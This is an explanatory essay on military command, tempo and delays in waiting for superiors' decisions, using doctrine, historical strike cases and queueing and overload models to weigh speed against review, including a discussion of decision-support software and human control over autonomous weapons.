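# Tempo, hiatus and the pressure to automate military command decisions

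## Tempo, hiatus and how military command works

Armed forces act through a hierarchy of headquarters. The top level sets an aim, each level below turns it into more detailed orders, and units act on those orders and send reports back up. This takes time, and sometimes a unit that is ready to move stands still because someone above it has yet to decide. The Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke already worried about such delays between 1857 and 1871, when he wrote that it would be wrong for an officer to have to wait for orders when nobody could give any. NATO's manual on land operations, *AJP-3.2*, printed the passage in an edition that NATO has since revised. Armies now look to software to shorten the wait, and in some cases to weapons that need little human direction once launched.

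An invented example can illustrate most of the terms. A battalion (several hundred soldiers) is advancing towards a river. Its orders are to stop on a ridge short of the water and protect the flank of its division, a formation of many thousands. At 10:00 the battalion's drone shows a bridge with no enemy on it. The enemy will return at 10:40, but nobody in the battalion knows that. The brigade, the headquarters directly above the battalion, has reserved any decision to cross the river, so the battalion commander has to ask for permission.

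### Command, control and intent

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) adopts NATO's definition of command as the authority that an individual member of the armed forces holds to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is the narrower authority a commander exercises over part of what subordinate organisations do, and it includes responsibility for putting orders into effect. For example, a brigade commander's right to send a battalion to a ridge is command, while a rule that nobody crosses a river without his approval is a means of control.

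People usually say "command and control", or C2, and may mean either the activity or the people, procedures and equipment behind it. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines command and control as the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander over the forces under him. Older American texts can confuse newcomers because the US Army for some years replaced "command and control" with "mission command", which is properly the name of one style of command, in which superiors state the purpose and subordinates choose the method. The 2019 edition separated the two terms again because soldiers had come to disagree about what "mission command" meant.

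An echelon is a level in the military hierarchy, such as a company, battalion, brigade, division or corps, in ascending order. At every echelon, the commander makes the decisions, and a staff collects information, gives advice, works out plans and writes the orders. According to the British Army's *Army Doctrine Publication Land Operations*, in an edition that the army withdrew in May 2022, the division or corps usually coordinates land operations with air forces, allies and civilian agencies, while brigades and battalions plan and carry out their own part. A higher headquarters therefore knows more about the wider operation and less about what is in front of any one unit.

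Distance from events also slows decisions. The US Marine Corps' *Creating Effective Command and Control* gives as a general rule that lower echelons decide faster, because a small-unit leader mostly judges things he has seen himself, while each commander above him is further from events. Our battalion commander can see the bridge, but the brigade commander has to rely on a message about it, which he receives along with messages from everyone else.

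In modern Western doctrine, the commander's intent keeps all these people working toward the same goal when the plan no longer fits the facts. The Marine Corps divides any mission into a task, the action to perform, and an intent, the result the commander wants from it. Events can make the task obsolete, but the intent usually lasts longer. Suppose the brigade's order gave the battalion the task of holding the ridge, with the intent that the division should be across the river by nightfall. With the bridge empty, the ridge looks like the wrong place to be, but the intent is unchanged.

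Whether the battalion commander may act on that reading depends on the method of command. Under what NATO calls detailed command, subordinates must consult the higher commander before they depart from the plan. NATO considers this method poor at exploiting fast changes and poorly suited to situations where communications fail, but adds that no commander relies purely on one method. The brigade in the example gives its battalions a good deal of freedom but makes an exception for the river.

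Sometimes there is no superior to ask. The UK Ministry of Defence points out that a commander who works with allies, civilian agencies or companies may have little or no control over them and has to rely on their cooperation. If the bridge had been in an allied army's sector, the battalion might have needed agreement from people its own brigade could not order to hurry.

### Tempo

The British Army defines tempo as "the rate of activity of operations relative to an enemy's," so a force cannot judge its tempo by its own speed alone. A battalion that needs fifty minutes to reach a bridge is too slow if the enemy will return there in forty, but fast enough if the enemy will take an hour.

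Both the British Army and the Marine Corps connect tempo with quick decisions, and the British Army adds that fast, good decisions are not enough, because action has to follow swiftly. Tempo can be divided into how fast a force decides, how fast it carries out its decisions, and how fast it switches from one action to the next. This last part, transition, is the easiest to forget, and it covers breaking off the current task, regrouping, refuelling or reloading, and getting new orders to the people who need them.

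In the example, the battalion commander takes five minutes to grasp what the drone shows and make up his mind. His lead company needs five more to leave its position and form up on the road, and then drives for fifteen. That makes twenty-five minutes out of the forty available. If *w* is the time spent waiting for the brigade, the company arrives before the enemy only if

*w* < 40 − (5 + 5 + 15) = 15 minutes.

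The brigade takes twenty-five. The company reaches the bridge at 10:50, ten minutes after the enemy.

The same calculation shows where extra speed would have helped. Vehicles twice as fast would have brought the company there at about 10:42, still too late, while halving the wait would have brought it there at about 10:37. This result depends entirely on how long each stage takes relative to the others. If the crossing had required two days of building a pontoon bridge, twenty-five minutes at the start would have made little difference. The stages can also overlap. If a company drives to the near bank while the brigade is still deciding, much of the wait adds no delay.

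The battalion could not extend the forty minutes, because the enemy had set that limit. The brigade still did not shorten its procedure to fit. Labbé (2000), in *Time, Tempo, and Command*, complained that many armies, including Canada's, had adopted doctrines built on speed while keeping staff procedures that treat time as something a headquarters can control.

C2COE, NATO's centre of excellence for command and control, uses "tempo" more narrowly than the British do. It reserves "speed" for the tactical level, where units fight, and "tempo" for the operational and strategic levels, where commanders run campaigns and wars. At the tactical level, it says, artificial intelligence is bringing the kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it) close to real time. At the operational level, it measures speed by the quality and timing of assessments, and holds that compressing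 the decision itself "changes nothing". That claim comes from a very short notice without supporting evidence, and it looks too strong, since a corps commander can also miss an opening by deciding late. But it is a useful warning against assuming that saving seconds at the gun will save days in the campaign. The British sense of tempo is more convenient for following a single decision up and down the hierarchy, because it applies at any level.

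### Hiatus, pause and exhaustion

A hiatus is an unplanned interval in which a force could act but waits for a decision. The word is used in its ordinary English sense and does not come from a military glossary. From 10:05, when the battalion commander knows what he wants to do, until 10:30, when the brigade replies, the battalion has the fuel, the road and the information it needs and is waiting only for permission.

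Jerae Perez, a US Army sergeant first class, describes the same gap at sea in *Weaponized Hesitation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). In his scenario, fishing boats close in on a friendly patrol craft in obvious coordination. The watch officer sees this on his screen, but treating civilian boats as hostile would have diplomatic consequences, and he does not feel entitled to make that judgement alone. He asks his superiors for clarification, and by the time they answer, the boats have achieved their aim. Perez places the delay between recognition and authorisation, and argues that an opponent who can predict it will plan around it. His example is hypothetical and comes from an opinion article, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that a hiatus can occur even when sensors and radios are working.

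Perez also grants that some delays are wise, and that the test is whether a force chose its tempo or had it imposed. British Army doctrine calls a chosen delay an operational pause, a temporary and deliberate halt to certain activities that a commander orders so that the force can rebuild its strength for the next stage. If the brigade had planned to hold everyone on the ridge until noon to refuel and bring up ammunition, the battalion's wait at 10:15 would have had a purpose as part of such a pause, though the empty bridge might have been a reason to cut it short.

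Such a pause is meant to avoid the culminating point, the time and place at which a force can no longer continue its operation under current conditions and so loses the initiative. A force can reach that point by running out of supplies or by taking heavy losses. A battalion with empty fuel tanks is not in a hiatus, because it could not move even if the brigade approved.

All of these halts look the same from the air, where an observer sees only a column of parked vehicles. Telling them apart takes records of who knew what, how much fuel the unit had, and when it asked for a decision and got one. Real halts are often a mixture of types. A battalion that waits an hour for orders will sensibly refuel in the meantime, and its war diary may well record the whole hour as a pause.

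### Boyd's decision loop

The usual picture of military decision-making comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. According to the British Army's account, Boyd wanted to know why American F-86 Sabres did so well against MiG-15s in the Korean War, when the MiG was in many ways the better aircraft. He concluded that the Sabre's bubble canopy let its pilot see more of the fight, and that its hydraulic controls let him change manoeuvre sooner. From this he developed the OODA loop, in which the pilot observes, orients himself, decides and acts, then observes the result and starts again. Boyd and others later applied the loop to organisations of every kind, advising them to go through it faster than their opponents and, where possible, to slow their opponents down.

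Orientation is the step at which a commander interprets what has been observed. The British Army considers it the most important of the four steps, because a wrong judgement there leads to wrong and possibly fatal decisions however fast the cycle runs. Suppose a drone shows a bridge with nobody on it. The enemy may have left it unguarded by mistake, or may have set a trap by wiring it with explosives or aiming artillery at it. If the commander mistakes a trap for an error, deciding in thirty seconds only means that the lead company is killed sooner.

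Critics find the loop too general to explain much, and they have a point, since it fits almost any deliberate activity. It has a more specific weakness for the study of waiting. Boyd began with a single pilot, who observed, judged and acted for himself. In the battalion's case, one headquarters observes and orients but another decides, and the second must observe and orient for itself, working from a report, before deciding. The "decide" step in the battalion's loop therefore contains another complete loop, which takes most of the twenty-five minutes.

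### Machines that advise and machines that attack

A decision-support system is software that sorts information and recommends or ranks options, but leaves the formal decision to a person. The battalion might have a program that scans the drone video, flags the empty bridge, compares the routes to it and drafts the message to the brigade. The UK Ministry of Defence proposes similar tools for higher headquarters. One would estimate how the parties to a conflict are likely to react to events, another would suggest conditions that a campaign has to bring about to reach its goal, and a third would follow the staff's planning discussions and point out inconsistencies in the reasoning. The proposals rest on research which suggests that developers could plausibly build such tools. The ministry wants a person to keep overall control and accountability, and it regards military decision-making by autonomous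 systems alone as an unlikely and unwanted legal outcome.

If such software had cut the battalion commander's five minutes to one, the company would have reached the bridge at 10:46 instead of 10:50. Perez makes the general point in Small Wars Journal that better sensors speed up detection but do not by themselves speed up authorisation. A tool at the brigade might have saved more time if the brigade spent its twenty-five minutes sorting through information. It would have saved little if the brigade commander was out of contact, or understood the request but was unsure whether to take the risk.

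A decision-support system gives advice that a person can ignore, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. For example, the battalion could send a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles until it finds a target, over the far bank to stop the enemy from coming back. If the munition is autonomous, a person decides to launch it and chooses the area, but the machine selects which vehicle to attack.

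Two phrases describe how much control a person keeps over a weapon after launch. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. (The UK Ministry of Defence also uses "human in the loop" for planning in which a machine offers support and a person makes the decision.) The same operator may sit at the same screen in both arrangements, but the results differ when he does nothing because he is busy, unsure or has lost the radio link. Suppose vehicles appear on the road to the bridge at 10:38 and he does not act. With a human in the loop, the munition keeps circling and the vehicles get through. With a human on the loop, it attacks, even if the vehicles are ambulances, unless its designers made it hold off when it loses contact.

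## How waiting for a superior's decision interrupts an operation

The battalion commander at the river knew what he wanted at 10:05 and got his answer at 10:30. Nobody at the brigade needs to be lazy or timid for that to happen. A request passes through several people on its way up and back down, and each of them needs a few minutes. With invented figures, the half hour might break down like this:

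| Step | What happens | Minutes | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The battalion sees the empty bridge and grasps what it means | 5 | 10:05 |
| Report | An officer writes the request and gets it through to the brigade | 3 | 10:08 |
| Staff queue | The request waits until someone on the brigade staff is free | 9 | 10:17 |
| Review | Intelligence officers look for signs of a trap, and a legal adviser checks the rules | 6 | 10:23 |
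| Decision | The brigade commander hears the case and makes up his mind | 3 | 10:26 |
| Transmission | The staff turns the decision into an order and sends it | 2 | 10:28 |
| Renewed check | The battalion makes sure that the bridge is still empty | 2 | 10:30 |

The six rows after recognition make up the battalion's twenty-five minutes of waiting, which had to be under fifteen for the company to reach the bridge before the enemy. If the brigade had picked up the request the moment it arrived, it would have saved nine minutes, and the company would have reached the bridge at 10:41, a minute after the enemy. Dropping the review instead would have got the company there at 10:44. Eliminating any one step would not have saved enough time, so the brigade would have had to shorten at least two.

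In general, let *T* be the time from the first sighting to a usable permission, *a* the time the unit then needs to act, and *L* the time the opening lasts. The unit succeeds only if

*T* + *a* < *L*.

In the river example, the comparison is 30 + 20 against 40. In practice nobody knows *L* beforehand, so each extra minute of waiting worsens the odds without any visible deadline passing. If a vehicle stays in one place for thirty minutes on average and is equally likely to leave in each minute it remains, the chance that it is still there after *t* minutes is *e*^(−*t*/30). That is 88% after four minutes, 43% after twenty-five and practically nothing after two days. A fuel depot stays where it is, so waiting two days may do no harm.

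### Where the minutes go

Reporting to a superior often requires someone to admit to a problem. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Reaching Moscow* (2026), a Ukrainian source imagines a Russian commander who is losing his radars to one or a handful of drone crews. The commander could ask higher command or his neighbours for help. The source thinks he probably won't, because his superiors would only ask how he can fail to deal with a single crew.

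This is a guess about an enemy's state of mind, but Ukrainian commanders have also kept problems from their superiors. Later in the war, according to Kyiv Post, some Ukrainian troops across the Oskil river were practically starving by mid-April because the Russians kept intercepting the boats and heavy drones that carried their supplies. A brigade or corps can pull such troops out in an emergency, though headquarters in Kyiv clears such moves in day-to-day operations. The local commanders sent no request, deciding instead to hide the problem and hope for the best.

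The next delay occurs in the staff queue. Competing requests make it worse, but a meeting schedule that the staff drew up for quieter days is enough to cause it. *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 1*, from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, describes a hypothetical division that loses half its bridging equipment in the middle of a river crossing. The commander wants a plan at once, but his staff will not hold its next meeting on courses of action (candidate plans for the mission) for three hours and will not publish new orders for fourteen.

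That scenario is made up, but the Center also draws on what observers have seen in exercises. Most of the people with the authority to make decisions work by day, and divisions typically leave a junior major in charge at night, when they do their most active fighting. If the enemy counterattacks at night, the staff first has to decide whether to wake the general. Units then lose several hours catching up with what happened overnight.

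Review takes time because the people at the front often lack information that somebody else has. Don Shepperd, a retired American major general, explained on CNN (2001) that a pilot can see a convoy but not who is inside the vehicles, which has to come from intelligence. Legal advisers may need the same information. If they start only after the intelligence officers finish, the unit waits for both checks in turn, when it could have waited only for the longer one if they had run at the same time.

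Delay at one step of a decision can add work at the others. The staff needs a commander who is awake, within reach and sure that the matter is his to decide, and his order then has to travel back down. By the time it arrives, the information he based it on is old, and somebody has to check it again. If the situation has changed, the request may have to start over. Observers of American exercises saw a similar problem when planning groups met at times that left their work out of date. The decision meetings then received inaccurate information and had to ask for more planning.

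### Russian fires in 2022

The nearest thing to a comparison comes from the invasion of Ukraine, where the Russian army used both a short and a long chain between detection and strike. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, published in 2022 by the London defence institute RUSI, reports that Russian units with their own drones could hit a target within three to five minutes of detecting it during the Donbas offensive. When the detection had to go through a fire-control headquarters, a fire mission took twenty to thirty minutes at the tactical level and around forty-eight hours at the operational level.

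RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* gives a similar pair of figures, three minutes and thirty minutes. A shell fired to 25 kilometres spends 75 seconds in the air, so three minutes is close to the physical limit, and the guns and shells cannot account for the other 27 minutes.

Detections spent part of those twenty-seven minutes waiting in a queue, rather than being deliberated over by generals. The headquarters added each new detection to the bottom of a list and worked through the list in order, unless someone higher up told it to put a particular mission first. A howitzer about to move could therefore wait behind a fixed target such as a trench. According to RUSI, the Russians had moved control of the guns upward partly because they were short of trained fire controllers. This suggests that they could not have fixed the problem just by delegating authority.

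RUSI's figures are hard to verify. It describes its 2022 report as "testimony rather than as an academic study" because much of the underlying material came from the Ukrainian General Staff and could not be made public. The figures for the fast and slow chains are also not directly comparable, since a unit with its own drone probably pursues different targets from those reported to a headquarters.

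Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, collected press interviews from the same months, and these vary even more. Russian fire hit one Ukrainian battery while it was still orienting itself, but other soldiers remembered a lag of nearly three hours between detection and fire. Soldiers under fire are unlikely to know when the enemy first spotted them, so the three-hour figure is a rough impression. Still, all these accounts fit the conclusion that Russian targeting was sometimes very quick but often was not.

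The chain was even longer for long-range missiles. According to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, information about Ukrainian air-defence systems had to go to the strategic command in Moscow and then to the military districts (the regional headquarters running the campaign), which worked it into a strike plan covering twenty-four hours. This worked well enough against targets that stayed in place. RUSI reports that the Russians engaged 75% of Ukraine's static air-defence sites in the first forty-eight hours of the war. The Ukrainians saved much of the rest by dispersing it, and RUSI attributes the Russian misses to late strikes, not a lack of intelligence.

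Russia later placed its air campaign under a more unified command, and from October 2022 it directed about 70% of its strikes at the Ukrainian energy grid. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans see military and economic reasons for that choice. It also suits a slow chain of command, because substations do not move. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans doubt that planning has become much faster. In the later years of the war, waves of strikes were typically four to eight days apart, and Russia got more out of each plan by prolonging the attack.

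Waiting for decisions held up troops as well as shells. Russian orders in 2022 rarely included an alternative in case the plan failed. When a plan no longer matched the facts, subordinate units asked higher headquarters for clarification and tended to freeze while it worked out a new one. This was a hiatus in the full sense, because the units could often have moved, and they did so quickly once the decision came. The retreat from Kyiv, for example, began with a rapid break from contact on both main axes. RUSI adds that the Russian military usually replaces or threatens officers who fail, which lends some support to the guess about the commander who kept quiet about his radars.

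### Mullah Omar's convoy, October 2001

On 7 October 2001, the first night of the American bombing of Afghanistan, a US drone followed a convoy believed to be carrying Mullah Mohammad Omar, the leader of the Taliban, but he escaped. The evidence is mixed on whether lawyers and distant headquarters made the United States miss its best chance to kill him, although people have since cited the episode as proof that they did.

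The journalist Seymour Hersh described the affair in the New Yorker within a week. According to Dawn's *US missed chance to kill Omar* (2001), Hersh relied on intelligence and military sources and wrote that the exact sequence of events was unclear. As The Independent relayed his account, word of the sighting eventually reached US Central Command in Tampa, Florida. By then the convoy had taken shelter in a building. Someone asked for a full-scale attack on the building, and General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, replied that there was a legal obstacle, the second of the night. The drone, an armed Predator, was finally ordered to fire a missile at the vehicles parked outside.

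A 2014 article reposted by the blog Strategic Study India (2014) gives a different order of events. The Predator circled above Omar's compound for two hours while American planners decided against bombing it, for fear of killing innocent people. Then a group came out, got into three vehicles and set off towards Kandahar. Franks was watching the drone's video in Tampa at the same time as the operators. If that is right, reporting to him took no time, and the delay must have come further along the chain.

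Another reconstruction, *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*, published by The Atlantic in 2015, describes unclear rules for using a remotely piloted aircraft to kill, which nobody had done before. Air Force operators were flying the Predator from the grounds of the CIA's headquarters in Virginia, with CIA analysts overseeing them. Franks maintained that he had the final say on firing. Yet an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia was supposedly running the whole air campaign, and it had F-16s with 1,000-pound bombs waiting 20 miles to the south. Its officers wanted to bomb the building where they believed Omar was, but Central Command and the CIA decided against it.

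The missed chance has at least three possible explanations. The sighting may have been slow to reach Tampa, the commanders may have disagreed about who was in charge, or they may have deliberately held back because they judged the risk to bystanders too high. Only the first two count as delays here, because the third is a decision not to bomb the compound, which a faster chain of command would only have delivered sooner. Shepperd, who was not giving a first-hand account, told CNN that the approval process had reportedly been too slow "because it was designed to prevent mistakes".

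### When nobody is sure what the incident is

Everyone watching Omar's convoy knew that they were at war with the man they were looking for, but in many encounters between armed forces it is unclear whether the two sides are at war. Perez, in Small Wars Journal, writes about what soldiers call the grey zone, meaning hostile activity that stays below the threshold of armed attack. He thinks such encounters produce a particular kind of delay, which he illustrates with an invented example of a patrol craft surrounded by fishing boats.

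His argument starts from the ordinary case, in which an enemy formation crosses a boundary, everyone agrees on what it is, and a subordinate can act on his superior's intent. The facts may be equally plain when fishing boats manoeuvre together around a patrol craft, but somebody has to declare whether this is fishing, harassment or aggression. Calling it harassment or aggression accuses another state, and a wrong declaration could bring a diplomatic protest, economic retaliation or strain within an alliance. People far outside the theatre therefore take an interest, and the authority to classify the incident moves up to them. Each layer along the way has a sensible reason to review the incident, but together the reviews take longer than the incident itself.

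Perez adds that the decision gets no easier as it moves up the chain of command. The higher levels bring the authority to accept the consequences, which has some value, but no additional knowledge of the boats.

An opponent can exploit the delay once it becomes regular. If a response reliably takes two hours and the boats need only one, they can finish and go home every time before it arrives. They gain a little from each incident without doing anything that would trigger an automatic reply. Perez complains about headquarters that react to every doubtful case in the same way. It follows, though he does not say so, that a force might reduce the damage by becoming harder to predict, even if its average response stayed as slow.

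The argument is plausible, but Perez does not show how much anyone has gained from the delay, and an opponent who relies on it has to stay below the threshold, which limits what he can take each time. Perez proposes settling in advance who may act in doubtful cases, as air-defence crews and some naval boarding forces already do.

A recent case from Romania suggests that this may not be enough. According to razomua.media, a small news outlet, Romania authorised its forces in May 2025 to shoot down Russian drones that violated its airspace. In a later incident, radar picked up a drone forty minutes before it struck and aircraft were available, but nobody shot it down. The outlet blames rules of engagement that did not suit a small drone manoeuvring over a residential area. If the account is accurate, the forces had general permission to fire but could not comfortably use it in this case. They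 may also have been right to worry about where the wreckage would fall.

### What the wait can prevent

Shepperd made his remark about Omar while discussing another convoy, which American aircraft had destroyed in December 2001, shortly before the inauguration of Afghanistan's new government. He implied that approval came faster by then. The convoy had reportedly fired missiles at the aircraft, and the pilots got permission to strike and killed many people. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), reports from the region put the dead at 65 and described them as supporters of the new government on their way to the ceremony. US officials dismissed those reports. Franks called the convoy "a good target", but said that an investigation would examine whether his forces had accidentally hit friends.

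Those first reports don't establish who was in the vehicles. But the two convoys, less than eleven weeks apart and under the same general, show why it is hard to judge an approval process by its failures. Officials frustrated by a target's escape talk to journalists, while a strike that a reviewer stops usually leaves no trace, because nobody finds out what it would have hit.

The Russian army in 2022 offers better evidence of what review catches, because it did little review. According to RUSI, Russian headquarters treated reports from the field as true unless something contradicted them. When the Ukrainians set out decoys and sent false radio traffic, the Russians almost always fired at these false targets. Russian gunners shelled positions that their targets had already left, then shelled the same targets again in their new positions. They also hit their own side, because drone operators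 presumed that troops moving back from the front were Ukrainian when some were Russians retreating or redeploying.

A second look might have caught many of these errors. The Russian chain through headquarters took up to thirty minutes and still let them through, because that time was spent waiting in line and nobody used it to check. A force can therefore easily suffer the delay without getting the benefits of review.

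A rough calculation can set them against each other. Let *p* be the chance that the target is not what the people at the front think it is, and *c* the share of such errors that a review would catch. Let *q* be the chance that a genuine target disappears during the review. If a wrong strike does harm *H* and a right one is worth *V*, the review is worth the wait when

*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *V*.

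Suppose the front is wrong one time in ten and the review catches half of those errors. A fifteen-minute review of the vehicle that stays for thirty minutes on average gives a *q* of about 0.4. The left side is then 0.05 *H* and the right side 0.36 *V*, so the review pays if a wrong strike is more than about seven times as bad as a right one is good. For an artillery round at an enemy trench it probably isn't. For a missile at a convoy that might be carrying families, or a shot that might start a war, it easily could be. (The formula ignores the chance that a wrong target drives away during the review as well, which counts slightly in favour of waiting.)

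Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on *c*. A few minutes of review can be very valuable if the reviewers know something that the people at the front do not. But if both are looking at the same blurred video, *c* is close to zero, and waiting loses opportunities without preventing many mistakes.

An American operation in Afghanistan some years after the Omar affair shows both effects in one morning. A dozen special operations soldiers were on the ground, and before dawn a Predator spotted two SUVs and a pickup truck full of people coming towards them. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* follows the radio traffic minute by minute. At 5:31 the commander of an AC-130 gunship, also overhead, warned that he had fuel for at most five more minutes unless he got a fire mission. He plainly wanted one, and so did the controller who directed the aircraft from the ground. The ground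 commander judged the vehicles too far away to justify an attack and chose to let the situation develop. The controller stressed that they needed positive identification before anyone could drop bombs. At 5:34 the gunship left.

By the standard of tempo, the wait was a failure because the force lost its most powerful aircraft. But the people in the vehicles were not the enemy, and the wait had saved them for the moment. The Predator kept watching. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, the convoy stopped at 6:15, and the drone's pilot, in Nevada, reported eighteen passengers getting out. His cameras had been on the vehicles for more than an hour by then, but the Americans were still mistaken about who was in the convoy, and they attacked it.

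## How a headquarters becomes overloaded

The battalion's request at the river spent nine of its twenty-five minutes waiting for someone on the brigade staff to be free. The nine minutes is an invented figure. The wait would be longer on a busier day, but it would not grow in proportion to the number of requests. A headquarters can take on a good deal of extra work with little visible effect, then slow down badly after a small further increase. This happens even if every answer is correct, and it gets worse if hurried answers are wrong and lead to new requests.

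### A single queue

Suppose a brigade can settle μ requests an hour on average and receives λ. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the simplest model in queueing theory gives the average time from a request's arrival to its settlement as

*W* = 1/(μ − λ).

A brigade that can settle 12 requests an hour needs five minutes for each. If 6 arrive every hour, the brigade is busy half the time, and the average request takes ten minutes, five of waiting and five of work. If 11 arrive every hour, the average rises to an hour.

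The battalion needed its answer in under fifteen minutes, so the average matters less to it than the chance of missing that limit. In this model the chance that a request takes longer than *t* hours is *e*^(−(μ − λ)*t*), which gives the following for a brigade that can settle 12 an hour:

| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average time | Share taking over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 22% |
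| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 47% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 61% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 78% |

Going from 6 requests an hour to 9 adds ten minutes to the average time, while going from 10 to 11 adds thirty. At 12 the formula no longer applies, because the queue never reaches a steady length.

A decision that misses its time limit can lose the whole opportunity. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a simulation of drones and ground vehicles that may act on a threat only after a human supervisor authorises it. The mission went ahead in every run when the supervisor's decision was delayed by up to ten seconds, but in none when the delay was twenty seconds, because the software discards a threat report after a fixed time. If the supervisor also had a queue of other requests, some decisions could come too late even if the average response time were good.

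The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that one person or team handles them one at a time, and that the time each one needs varies a good deal. If every request took exactly five minutes, the average at 11 an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60. Requests that come in bursts, as they do in a battle, push it back up. A second officer with the same authority and speed, sharing the queue, would bring it down to a little over six minutes. That helps with routine matters, but not with a decision that the brigade commander has reserved for himself. Moving urgent requests to the front speeds those up but delays the others, and the overall average stays the same unless the staff can tell beforehand which requests will be quick.

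The averages also describe a steady state, and few battles last long enough to reach one. At 11 requests an hour, a brigade starting with an empty queue would need a day or more of constant traffic before the average wait approached an hour. Short surges are easier to work out directly. If 15 requests an hour arrive for two hours, the brigade falls six requests behind, and the next request waits half an hour before anyone looks at it. If traffic then drops to 6 an hour, the staff catches up in about another hour.

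That recovery also depends on the assumption that requests are independent. In the simple queue, a late or careless answer does not affect how many requests arrive next.

### Wrong answers that come back as new work

Kott, Hubbard and Martin dropped that assumption in *Instability of Distributed Decision Making in Command and Control Systems* (2001). They argued that what they called autocatalytic decision overload may be a key mechanism in the catastrophic collapse of command systems. In chemistry, an autocatalytic reaction is one whose own product speeds it up. Similarly, an overloaded headquarters makes more mistakes, and correcting them adds to its load. Russian gunners added to their own work in a similar way in 2022, when they shelled positions that their targets had left and then had to shell the same targets again.

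In a simple form, the idea needs a pair of difference equations, which calculate each period from the one before:

*x*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) + *r*(*t*)

*r*(*t* + 1) = *K* × *f*(*x*(*t*)) × *x*(*t*)

Here *x* is the number of orders the headquarters has to produce in a period. Of these, *u* come from outside events, and the rest, *r*, correct earlier mistakes. The function *f* is the share of orders that turn out wrong, and *K* is the number of new orders that each wrong one requires. If *K* is 1.5, two wrong orders require three new ones.

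The share of wrong orders follows an S-shaped curve:

*f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*x* − *a*)/*b*))

The parameter *a* is the load at which half of all orders are wrong, and *b* sets how gradually the share of wrong orders rises with load. With *a* = 100 and *b* = 10, fewer than 5% of orders are wrong at a load of 70, about 27% at 90, and 73% at 110.

If the load is to stay the same from one period to the next, *x* must equal *u* + *K* *f*(*x*) *x*. Rearranging gives the equilibrium condition

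*u* = *x*(1 − *K* *f*(*x*)).

At small loads *f* is close to zero, so the right side is nearly equal to *x* and rises with it. As the load grows, errors become more frequent and the right side starts to fall. Its peak is the largest number of outside orders that the headquarters can handle while getting most of them right. For *K* = 1.5 the peak comes at a load of about 76, where 8.3% of orders are wrong, and *u* is 76 × (1 − 0.125), or about 66.5. For *K* = 0.5 it comes at a load of about 90, where 27% are wrong, and *u* is about 78. Both limits are well below 100, so a commander who took *a* for his capacity would think he had spare capacity when he had none.

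Above the limit, the outcome depends on *K*. If *K* is 1.5, the load in the equations grows without end. If *K* is 0.5, each round of corrections is smaller than the mistakes that caused it, so the load levels off. With 78 outside orders per period, the headquarters ends up producing about 155, nearly all of them wrong. It does not recover when outside orders fall back to 77, a level that a headquarters that had never collapsed could handle indefinitely. It recovers only when they drop below about 67.

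A surge can have the same effect in a headquarters that is normally well within its limit. With *K* = 1.5 and 60 outside orders per period, the steady load is about 62. If 20 extra orders arrive in a single period, the load jumps to 82 and then gradually falls. If 25 arrive, it jumps to 87 and keeps rising, even though outside traffic has returned to 60. An enemy therefore needs to cause such a surge only once, and could attempt it with decoys and false radio messages like those the Ukrainians used. *Prediction in Cyber Security* (2018) counts overload and self-reinforcing error among the malfunctions that an attack can cause in a decision-making organisation.

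### Is the error curve realistic?

These results depend on *f* staying low at first and then climbing steeply. There is good evidence that hurried people make more mistakes, but much less evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews about a century of experiments on how people trade accuracy for speed. In one of the first, in 1911, people judged which of two lines was longer, and their accuracy varied with the time they took. The leading explanation is that people collect evidence bit by bit and answer once they have enough. Under time pressure they answer with less evidence, so random noise in it is more likely to mislead them.

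*Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* used a task closer to military identification, in which participants judged whether two faces showed the same person. When they had only two seconds, their accuracy fell to 58% on pairs showing different people, not far above guessing, but hardly changed on pairs showing the same person. That would be worrying for anyone checking whether a vehicle belongs to the enemy. Participants were clearly worse at the different-person pairs overall, but the difference in how time pressure affected the two kinds of pair just missed statistical significance.

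By contrast, *The impact of time limitation* reports an experiment in which people made decisions in a queueing system, with and without time limits. Many did equally well either way. Others did worse with a limit, but tightening it did not worsen their performance further. If staff officers behaved the same way, errors would jump when a time limit was imposed and then stay flat, with no steep climb near *a*.

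All of this concerns individuals doing small tasks, often in seconds. A headquarters has several people who can catch each other's errors, and it can ignore requests when overloaded, which the equations do not allow. Kott and colleagues did not calibrate their abstract model against a real headquarters or test it on one, and the values of *a*, *b* and *K* used above are only illustrations. The model explains how a collapse could come suddenly and outlast its cause, but it can't be used to work out how many requests a particular brigade can take or how often headquarters have failed in this way.

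### How overload spreads

Kott and colleagues also extended their model to complex networks, since a struggling headquarters rarely keeps its mistakes to itself. A simple hierarchy is enough to see overload and wrong decisions pass from one level to another. Suppose a brigade receives 70 outside orders per period, slightly above its limit, and its division receives 55, comfortably below. Both have *K* = 1.5, and every second wrong order at the brigade also produces a request for the division to sort out. Their loads then develop like this:

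| Period | Brigade | Division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 56 |
| 2 | 75 | 58 |
| 3 | 79 | 59 |
| 4 | 82 | 61 |
| 5 | 88 | 63 |
| 6 | 100 | 67 |
| 7 | 147 | 84 |
| 8 | 289 | 150 |

For five periods, the division would look at most slightly busy to an observer. By the time its load looks alarming, the brigade below it has already collapsed, and the division collapses one period later. In a real hierarchy, the division would then send its own bad orders down to the brigade and the brigade's neighbours.

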